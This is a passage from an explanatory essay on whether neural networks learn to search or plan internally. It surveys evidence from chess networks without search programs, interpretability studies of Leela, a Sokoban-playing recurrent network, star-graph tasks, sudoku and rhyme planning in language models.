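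Mathematicians are still far from results of that kind. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a proof that two researchers noticed in a long OpenAI paper from November 2026. It shows that in circuits that check a list of *n* items for duplicates, the number of gates needed grows slightly faster than *n*, by a factor of some power of log *n*. That was a breakthrough because earlier results for general circuits and similar problems had not got beyond a fixed multiple of *n*. To rule out manageable advice for the Facebook problem, someone would have to show that the number of gates it needs eventually outgrows *n*^2, *n*^3 and every other fixed power of *n*.

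### Why examples of hard problems tend to be easy

Even if suitable weights exist, training has to find them, which usually requires examples with correct answers. Gal Yehuda, Moshe Gabel and Assaf Schuster argued in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) that such examples are hard to produce for the problems where they would be most useful.

A program can produce networks of friends, each correctly labeled by whether it contains a group of 300 mutual friends. For a "yes", the program can put such a group into a random network, which determines the label without solving the problem. For a "no", it might give everyone fewer than 299 friends. In both cases, the program's random choices serve as a short proof of the label, since anyone can rerun the program with the same choices and get the same example.

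Theorists believe that the hardest NP problems have some "no" cases that have no short proof. Nobody has proved this belief, and doing so would settle P versus NP. If they are right, a fast program can never produce those cases with their correct labels. Yehuda and colleagues proved, on this assumption, that any fast generator of labelled examples for such a problem draws them from an easier subproblem. They also tested networks on a problem about database queries and found that common ways of generating data lead people to overestimate their models' accuracy.

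Developers can get around this by running slow computations that solve difficult cases exactly, at least for small inputs. They can also reward a model's own solutions when these pass a check, but that helps only on problems the model already solves some of the time.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to medicine, where labels come from experiments and not from a fast program. A similar bias could still arise, because the diseases people have managed to treat may be easier on average than the rest. A model trained on them could do very well on held-out examples of treated diseases and much worse on a disease no one has been able to treat.

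### From the worst case to a real disease

Most of these results are about the worst case. A problem that is hard in this sense has no fast method that solves every instance, but a fast method might still solve nearly all the instances that people care about. Liu and colleagues qualify their own hypothesis in this way, and add that an approximate answer, which a parallel computation may be able to supply, is often good enough. Fortnow likewise accepts that P and NP could differ while neural networks "work just fine" on the problems that matter in practice.

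Finding the shortest round trip through a list of places is a standard example of a hard NP problem. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, where the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, it took another fourteen months to prove that no shorter route existed, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. Helsgaun's program did search, by repeatedly exchanging a few links in a route, but it examined a negligible fraction of the possible routes. Similarly, a doctor who needs a drug that works can use one without proof that it is the best possible.

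In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model where the chain sits on a cubic grid. Yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. The proof is about solving the problem for every chain the model allows, whereas natural selection has tended to eliminate proteins that don't fold reliably. A network that learns from real proteins needs to handle only the kinds that occur in nature.

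Worst-case hardness describes infinite families of problems, so it doesn't apply to the single question of what cures a particular disease. Any single question with a fixed answer has a trivial program that prints the answer. Likewise, if some compound cures the disease, some setting of a model's weights makes it name that compound immediately. The difficulty is reaching those weights through training before anyone knows the cure. Biology at least has regularities that training can use, unlike a hash function, which gives similar strings unrelated outputs.

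The hash game is easier than medicine in one respect, because its rules contain everything a player needs to find the best move. A cure may depend on something that nobody has measured, such as what an unstudied protein does in patients. If nothing in the model's training or input determines that fact, someone has to run an experiment to find it out.

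## Chess networks that play without a search program

Unlike the hash game, chess has regularities that a network can learn. Most strong chess programs combine a network with a separate search program, so researchers can switch the search off and measure how well the network plays alone. They can also look inside the network for signs that it has learned to search.

### Two predictions from 2019

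A chess program usually runs a tree search. It considers its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, then picks the move with the best prospects. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network of tuned heuristics would not be enough for games like chess. They noted that the best programs added a tree search written by programmers. They wrote that an ordinary network trained to play well without one "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search".

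Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments. He expected that "a very large bundle of learned heuristics" could play chess well with enough capacity and training, and suggested all the world's computing resources at the time. He added that AlphaZero's network might already do so without its tree search. One of the paper's authors replied that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, one title below grandmaster, and suspected that it did some searching internally. Shah thought that even if it did, a larger network trained the same way would no longer need to search.

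At Shah's suggestion, the authors added a footnote limiting their claim to reasonable amounts of computation, which rules out a giant lookup table.

### Learning from a search engine's verdicts

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search program's skill a network could learn. They downloaded 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, searched for 50 milliseconds to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates from about 530 million positions, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

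The largest network was a transformer with 270 million weights in 16 layers. It took in a position and one legal move, and estimated the chance of winning. To play, a small program ran the network once for each legal move and chose the move with the highest estimate.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player 100 points stronger than an opponent scores about 64% on average, and one 400 points stronger scores about 91%. Ratings depend on the group of players, so ratings from different groups are hard to compare. In fast games against humans on Lichess, the network reached 2895, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. When it played mainly against other programs on the same site, it reached 2299.

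The paper suggests several reasons for this gap. People tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may be on different scales. Programs are also better at exploiting mistakes. In most of the games the network lost to them, a single tactical blunder decided the result.

Memorization explains little of the network's strength. About 14.7% of the positions in the test games also appeared in the training data, but most of these were from the opening moves. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each with one correct sequence of moves, although only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

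Its skill depended on the usual starting position, though. In Fischer random chess, the pieces move as usual but the back row starts in a shuffled order. A smaller network with 9 million weights, trained on the same data, fell from 2054 to 1539 Elo when it played this variant against programs.

The search engine Stockfish also chose some of the network's moves, though only in positions that were already close to won. The network gave a checkmate in three moves and one in five the same score, a 100% chance of winning, so it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice.

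### How much a search program adds

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Each has a network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for every legal move, and the value output estimates who will win. The tree search uses the policy to select moves to explore and the value to evaluate the positions it reaches. The table shows the results with the search limited to 400 simulations per move and with the search removed.

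| Player | How it chose a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy output alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value output for each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy output alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value output for each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's 270-million-weight network | Estimate for each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
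| Stockfish | Search for 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Tree search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. But Leela without a search program came within 178 points of AlphaZero with one. The comparison is rough because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they see, but better training made up for much of the missing tree search.

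The DeepMind network was still 412 points behind Stockfish, which had supplied its training data. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap.

### Scoring every move or naming one

A chess system that scores each of about 30 legal moves and picks the best is searching, though only one move ahead and in a loop outside the network. A network that produces its move in one forward pass is a fairer test of direct output.

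Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to name a move directly, by having it copy Stockfish's preferred move. In a comparison of networks with 9 million weights, it solved 65.7% of the puzzles, against 83.3% for the network that scored every move. The scoring network had learned from about 30 times as many examples, but when the researchers trained both on the same number, the network that named moves directly was still about 250 Elo points weaker.

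They suspected the training data was the problem, because an example that contains only the best move doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. They predicted that training on Stockfish's full ranking of moves would close most of the gap.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, provide some support for this. They trained a transformer with 243 million weights on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played with tree search. Leela networks learn to predict how often the search visited each move, which is more informative than the final choice alone. The new network reached 2347 Elo when it named its move directly and 2385 when it scored every legal move. When naming its move directly, it played slightly better than DeepMind's largest network with about a thirtieth of the computation. The two networks also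 differ in design, so richer training data may not fully explain the result.

### Search-free networks in 2026

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe an improved version of the design in *Chessformer*. It treats the 64 squares as tokens and adjusts the attention between them to suit the position. This version added more than 100 Elo points to the full Leela program, which then beat Stockfish in some computer tournaments. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call Leela's released Chessformer the strongest network that plays without search.

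They avoid calling it a grandmaster, however, because such labels rest on fast online games or on tournaments between programs, and online ratings run well above those from games played in person. They know of only one other record against a person, five games against a player rated 2100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), an interpretability paper, reports the same result for Leela's BT4 network and gives the score as 5–0 to the network, which used a single forward pass for each move. No one has tested these networks in games with long time limits, where strong humans make fewer mistakes.

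*CHSM8* (2026) rated several recent search-free networks on one scale by having them play Stockfish. The strong ones, including DeepMind's 2024 networks and Maia-3, which was trained to predict human moves, scored between about 2230 and 2580. The paper also rated ChessLFM, a weaker network with its own search. Searching raised ChessLFM's rating from 1687 to 2001 but took about 30 times as long per move. Two of the new CHSM8 networks, using one forward pass per move, scored about 50 to 70 points higher than ChessLFM did with search.

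The same network plays much better with a search program. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network played at 1,658 Elo on its policy output alone and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrank as the search grew, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. For the best full programs, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a different scale.

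A network can play very strong chess without a search program, though adding one makes it play much better. The ratings are consistent with both predictions from 2019, because a network could reach 2300 by using heuristics or by running a small search in its activations.

### Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Like the newer Chessformer, the network has one token for each square of the board, so researchers can examine what information it keeps at a particular square, and when.

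The researchers chose positions where simple rules were unlikely to work. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those that a weaker Leela network failed to solve and the stronger one solved, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network uses information about that rook move when it selects the knight move.

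Their first experiment used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state and measures the effect. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker one. They ran the strong network on both boards, then ran it on the original board again with the activations at one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered board.

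If the replaced activations contained nothing important, the network should still have preferred the correct move. Replacing the activations at the third move's destination (h4 in the example) had a large effect in the middle layers. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect that would lower it from 50% to only 37%. In the later layers, influence shifted from the third move's destination to the first move's.

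This suggests that information moves from h4 to g6 through successive layers, and the second experiment looked for the connections that carry it. Each attention layer has several "heads", which copy different kinds of information between squares. One head in layer 12 often copied information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The number controlling that connection is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, and the researchers set only that one to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the odds of the correct move at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 18% would. Deleting all 4,095 other connections in the same head had a much smaller effect.

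Other heads each linked squares that a particular type of piece, such as a knight, bishop or rook, could move between. In the example, a rook head could link h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. When the researchers stopped the matching heads from passing on information from the third move's square, the odds of the correct first move fell by a similar amount or more in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute some of the consequences of a move before playing it.

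The third experiment used a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. Given the first move's destination, the probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so most of the information must have come from Leela's training. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, but the first two experiments show that changing the information at these squares changes the network's move.

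Together, the experiments show look-ahead but not search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the correct line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compared it with others. They also don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their selection favoured difficult tactics, especially sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

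### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh move was weak. A probe identified its destination more often than with a random network, but its accuracy was low.

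Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two different first moves a probability of about one half each. Call the lines starting with these moves A and B. If the network evaluates both lines, disturbing its information about the follow-up moves in B should make it more likely to start A. This often happened, and it also worked with A and B swapped.

That is the best evidence in chess for search inside a forward pass, because the network represents two candidate moves, and information about where each one leads affects which one it ranks higher. But the effects were smaller than in the puzzles with a single line, and a search over two moves is very small. If a player has 30 options at every turn, there are about 22 billion lines of seven moves. Chess programs skip most of these, but AlphaZero's search in the DeepMind tournament still ran 400 simulations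 before each move.

The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's destination, and it mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Probes could find the opponent's replies in the activations, but patching a reply's own square had no significant direct effect. This is puzzling because the value of a move in an ordinary tree search depends on the opponent's best reply. The network may store this information in a form that patching one square at a time misses.

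However, some heads treated the fifth and seventh moves much as they treated the third, so the network seems to have learned a procedure that works at more than one distance. Cruz concluded that the experiments could not distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may be hard to separate here because a rule such as "a rook arriving on this square gives checkmate, so prefer the sacrifice that clears its path" is a pattern heuristic, but applying it requires representing a future move.

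### Solutions that the network finds and discards

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, switched off the later layers of the same Leela network and used its output stage to select a move from what the earlier layers had computed. Repeating this for each layer showed how the selected move changed during a forward pass.

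The network played at 2268 Elo when complete but only 1082 with its last four layers switched off, so those layers contribute most of its strength. But in many puzzles, an earlier layer favored the winning move and the final output did not. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. About 46% ended in checkmate.

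They repeated the look-ahead experiments on this collection and found much the same pattern. The third move's square still influenced the probability of the correct first move, and the same head still carried information between the squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The network still seemed to look ahead, but later layers overrode the result.

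The moves that replaced the solutions were usually quieter. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involved giving up material, which is a bad idea in most positions. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers added a vector to the activations near the end of the network. The vector reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

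Leela's value output can evaluate the position after any move if a program makes the move and runs the network again. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this evaluation was better for the player after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. A program that compared just these two positions would therefore have corrected nearly all the errors. In these puzzles, the policy's single pass does not reliably choose the move that the value output rates higher once the move is made. A full tree search also solved forgotten puzzles when it had enough time.

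### How the 2019 predictions look now

Hubinger and colleagues expected something like a tree search, and researchers have found parts of one in a chess network that plays strongly without a search program. The network represents future moves, computes some of their consequences and, in certain puzzles, compares alternative continuations. So even without a search program, it probably does more than match the present position to a stored response.

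Shah's bundle of heuristics also describes much of what researchers have found. The look-ahead depends on the type of position, and a general preference for safety sometimes overrides it. Nobody has found a procedure in the network that expands a tree of moves and replies and passes the values back to the start. The experiments could have missed one, since they test particular squares and heads, but the forgotten puzzles are hard to explain if such a procedure controls the output.

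Nearly all this evidence comes from puzzles, which may be a poor guide to ordinary play. Miłosz and colleagues found that further training on puzzles alone gave a network the largest gains in tactics but lowered its strength in games by about 260 Elo points. In quiet positions without a forced win, networks may rely on different computations that nobody has examined as closely.

It is also uncertain how far a network could get if search had never guided its training. Stockfish's search labelled DeepMind's data, and tree search produced the games from which Leela's networks learned. Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's strongest network further on games against itself, with no tree search during training or play. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four from 77% to 81%. In most of the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the winning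 move second or third. The extra training produced no new solutions where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%.

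## Planning inside networks on puzzles, graphs and text

The chess experiments found parts of a search but no complete procedure. Researchers have come closer to finding one in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. This network has only about 1.3 million weights, roughly one eightieth as many as the Leela network, so the researchers could inspect every channel in which it stores information.

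### A network that paces before it acts

In this version of Sokoban, a worker must push four boxes onto four marked squares on an eight-by-eight grid. The worker can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible to solve.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the game. The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and it carries activations over from one move to the next. It learned only from rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. The researchers gave it no search program, solved levels or model of the rules.

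*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six "thinking steps", during which the network repeatedly sees the opening position before it may move, raise its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with these steps, the network placed the first box about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

The network also often walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. When they trained new versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the networks stood still more often, in place of many of the circling steps. The circles therefore seem to give the network more time to compute.

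Needing time is not evidence of search, though, and that question requires a look at the activations.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the network's activations which direction the worker will next step onto each square from, if ever, and which direction the worker will next push a box off it, if ever. When these predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes become more accurate over the thinking steps. In some levels the network first forms a direct route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

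To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short one. They added the activation pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the worker took the long route in 98.8% of cases. In levels where the choice was between routes for a box, the method worked in 80.6% of cases. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in only 27.8% of cases for the worker and 4.1% for boxes.

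In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then read the plan without probes. Each layer stores 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that the worker will push a box on that square to the right. A route two squares down and two squares right appears as two high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold such paths. Erasing what those channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

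The network builds a route in stages:

1. Short path segments appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. The weights extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a segment and erase it. Another route can then take its place.
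4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, but one was slightly stronger and soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

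The weights that extend a path encode where each push would take a box, so they form part of a transition model, which represents how actions change the board. A path's strength works somewhat like a value function, an estimate of how good an action is. The slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by the same group, call it "sort of a value function". Training penalised every step, but path strength doesn't reflect a route's length. The network still tends to take short routes because their two ends meet sooner.

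This meets the working definition of search. The network generates alternative routes and adjusts their strength in response to obstacles and targets, and these strengths determine which route the worker follows. It resembles the sudoku network, which was a borderline case, but here researchers can identify the competing routes and the connections that select between them. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. That is more debatable, because the definition requires an explicit objective and the preference for short routes is only a side effect of how paths grow.

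A year earlier, in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues at the same laboratory had concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing plans. They had failed to find a value for each plan, and the levels where thinking steps helped most were not those where A* explores the most positions. The later study found the competition by examining the weights directly. Failing to find search in a network is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent, including in chess.

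Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well. The network's activations have the same layout as the board, and it uses the same weights on every square and in every round, so unlike a standard transformer, it has to learn how to extend a path only once. But even with a modified output stage, the network could solve zigzag corridors only on boards up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. In the later study, making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40 by 40 level, so the original weights were apparently too weak to sustain long paths. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and a second network design, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

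### The star-graph task

Language models have no board built into their activations, so researchers have given them a simpler planning problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central point. A small example has two arms:

- 7 → 12 → 45 → 3
- 7 → 28 → 9 → 61

The model receives the links in random order, such as 9→61, 7→12, 45→3, 7→28, 12→45 and 28→9, rather than laid out in arms as above. It has to give the route from 7 to 61. The first step is the hard part because nothing about the links 7→12 and 7→28 shows which of them leads to 61.

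One solution is to follow each arm outwards and see where it ends, which is a small search. An easier one is to work backwards from the goal, 61. Only 9 leads to 61, only 28 leads to 9, and 28 is next to the start, so the answer begins with 28. This takes several sequential steps but never compares alternatives. A model can therefore pass the test by looking ahead without searching.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 such graphs. The models fit the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random. The follow-up paper *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this failure occurred even with only two arms.

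The cause is the way language models are usually trained. As the model learns to predict each token, it is shown the correct tokens that come before. Once it has seen 28, it can find the next point by looking for the link that starts with 28, and so on to the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. The model quickly learns to predict every token except the first this way, and the first alone gives it little to learn from. An error in any of the steps needed to trace the arm usually makes the answer wrong, so training doesn't reward a partly correct procedure.

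Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models had to write the route backwards, from 61 to 7, they learned it easily, even from scratch. The other change made the models predict the whole route without seeing any of its correct tokens. This was often too difficult, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the points nearest the goal first. The networks could represent a solution, but ordinary training did not lead them to it.

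### Graph search with easier examples

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had more success with graphs of many shapes. Their models had to name the next point on a route to a goal. In random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and models trained on these did badly when the goal was further away. The researchers therefore generated graphs that needed short and long look-ahead equally often, and in which simple heuristics didn't help. A six-layer transformer trained on these graphs solved nearly every new graph of the same sizes.

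They also traced how the network did so. For each point in the graph, it stores a set of points reachable from that point, and each layer merges these sets. If point 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, the next layer can record that 1 leads to 5. The sets can double in size with every layer, so six layers could in principle cover a chain of 64 points. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar doubling for transformers that write out their route.

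This is a wide, shallow kind of search. The network simultaneously computes what each point leads to, so it needs no rule for choosing which branch to explore first.

The method became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and fewer training runs with eight-layer models succeeded. At a fixed graph size, larger models did not need noticeably less training to learn the task. Writing out steps reduced the number of layers required, but the models still struggled with larger graphs. These transformers were very small, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

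### Discovering a strategy and executing it

The two studies seem to conflict, since one found complete failure and the other found look-ahead over many steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, argue that the studies measured different abilities. Training that mixes easy and hard graphs lets a model learn a short procedure first and then extend it. Success after such training shows what a model can execute, but not what it can discover when every example is hard.

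To test discovery, Xu and colleagues returned to star graphs and trained each model on a single arm length. The model had to name the first point without written reasoning, and learned only from whether that point was right. The number of latent steps, or depth, is the number of points on each arm beyond the centre, so the example with 7 and 61 has three. The table shows the greatest depth at which each model did detectably better than chance.

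| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

When the researchers instead taught models to write out the steps back from the goal, the models solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates.

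Increasing model size helped much more with the number of arms than with their length. The smallest model failed on graphs with ten arms of three points, which Qwen 2.5-7B solved perfectly. But every fine-tuned model failed on a graph with two arms of six points, which has only 13 points. The GPT-5.4 figure is not directly comparable, because users can't fine-tune that model. Newer models can solve more without visible reasoning, so the limit may have risen since.

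Models could apply a strategy on deeper graphs than those on which they could discover it. Models trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight never rose above chance, but the best models trained on shallower graphs could use what they had learned at depths of up to eight. When Qwen 2.5-7B answered wrongly, 95% of its answers were points further along the correct arm, which suggests that it started at the goal, worked backwards and stopped too soon.

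These limits apply to the number of sequential steps, not the number of candidates. Like the earlier experiments on chains of facts, they suggest that a model could name a cure immediately only if few steps remained to derive it. Star graphs deliberately offer few clues, but in medicine, partial clues might let a model skip steps or, as the mixed graphs did, let it learn a long procedure from easier cases.

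### Puzzles where the search made no difference

A system can also include a search that contributes nothing to its answers. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (Komissarov, 2026) studies a sudoku network that keeps a list of possible digits for each cell. After each forward pass, a program deletes the digits that the network rates as unlikely. If several digits remain in a cell, the program guesses one, and if it reaches a contradiction, it starts again. An exact checker rejects any incorrect grid. The design looks like step-by-step deduction combined with search.

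Komissarov built a version with a stronger search, which could return to an earlier guess and remember grids that had failed. This made no difference on 180 new six-by-six puzzles with 20 clues each, because one forward pass had already reduced every blank cell to a single digit. All six search methods Komissarov compared solved all 180 puzzles.

On puzzles with only 14 clues, every method solved the same 137 of 180, although the better search cut the number of wrong grids sent to the checker from 74,864 to 50. In each of the 43 failures, the first pass had deleted a digit that the solution needed. Deleted digits never return, so no later search could succeed.

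The errors came from patterns the network had learned for particular digits. Sudoku's rules treat all digits alike, so swapping every 1 with every 4 leaves an equivalent puzzle. Komissarov ran the network on eight relabelled copies of each puzzle and kept a digit unless the network eliminated it in all eight. The system then solved all 180 puzzles without retraining. On nine-by-nine puzzles with 25 clues, relabelling the digits during training raised the success rate from below 1% to 96.5%. None of those test solutions matched a training solution, even after relabelling digits or rearranging rows and columns, so the network was not recalling stored grids.

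This is good evidence that a single pass can produce a complete answer that is new to the model, without the surrounding search program. But these puzzles require little search by any method. An ordinary solver needed a median of zero guesses on the six-by-six puzzles and three on the nine-by-nine ones. The study also did not examine whether the network compares digits internally during its pass.

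The result changed in another test, which gave no clues. The system had to colour 40 blank points with three colours so that linked points always differed. Because the colours are interchangeable, any point in a solvable graph could have any colour, so the system can't deduce anything until it makes a first choice. On the graphs with the fewest links, one pass settled only 1.4% of the points. Going back to earlier guesses now raised accuracy, by an average of 2.9 percentage points over three training runs. On graphs with somewhat more links, the original system solved none, though a simple backtracking program typically solved them in about a millisecond.

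If the known biology narrows the search for a cure to one compound, a model might compute the answer directly, as with the sudoku grids. If many early choices look equally good and most of them fail later, the search is more like the colouring problem.

### Planning a line of verse

Planning in text is harder to study, because nobody can list all the correct answers. The rhyming experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, published by Anthropic in 2025, used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers suppressed the planned rhyme "rabbit". They also inserted the concept "green", and the model wrote a different line that led up to that word.

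This is look-ahead, but the experiment did not show that the model rated one rhyme against another. Taufeeque and colleagues add that such explanations of language models hold only for the prompt examined, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban weights covers every level.

Later tests suggest that this kind of planning is not general. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, handled the same rhyming task by improvising one word at a time. It planned on some programming problems and improvised on others that were very similar. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size among Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights. These models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom shaped much of the line around it.

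### Producing something new

A rhyme has to fit an existing line, but in more open tasks a model has to choose the problem as well as the answer. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare this to inventing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before "shoes" and "spies", although it comes last in the joke.

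They turned this into a task with made-up symbols. Each "parent" symbol has several "children", and the model must output two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. It has to learn the family links from examples and then produce combinations it has not seen. The natural method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. For the same reason as in the star graphs, ordinary training instead encourages the model to name the parent after seeing both children, so it never has to learn to choose the parent in advance. It must then learn each pair of children that go together. With 100 parents and 50 children each, the natural method requires learning about 5,000 links, while the other requires learning about 250,000 pairs.

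Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. On this task and a related one, training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict several tokens at once raised the score nearly fivefold. With ordinary training, the model repeated far more of its training examples than it did with multi-token training.

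In another experiment, the researchers put a string of random characters before each training example. Given a new random string, a model could produce a new valid combination even when it always output its most probable token. The variety therefore came from the model's response to the string rather than from random choices between tokens. They don't know why this works.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe such tasks as requiring search and planning. Under the narrower definition used here, the symbol task doesn't require search, because a model that picks any parent and then two of its children has no bad candidates to reject. The task shows that a network can produce valid new combinations once it has learned the right structure, but it leaves out the hard part of finding a cure, which is identifying the rare combination that works. The researchers also stress that their combinations are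 new only in a limited sense, since they follow the same pattern as the training examples.

Miconi, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, aimed for a stronger kind of novelty. They trained an agent in environments built from several elements. The agent encountered each element and each pair of elements, but never one particular full combination or the task it created. It could try out actions in a learned model of its environment before taking real ones, and training favoured tasks on which this "thinking" improved performance. On the withheld task, the agent simulated alternative courses of action and then succeeded on its first real attempt.

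Here search produced a solution that was new to the system. But the researchers had given the agent a separate simulation phase, so the search did not have to fit into one forward pass. The agent also had to have already learned how the elements interact, and for many untreated diseases nobody knows the equivalent interactions.

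## How AI systems have found drugs and proteins

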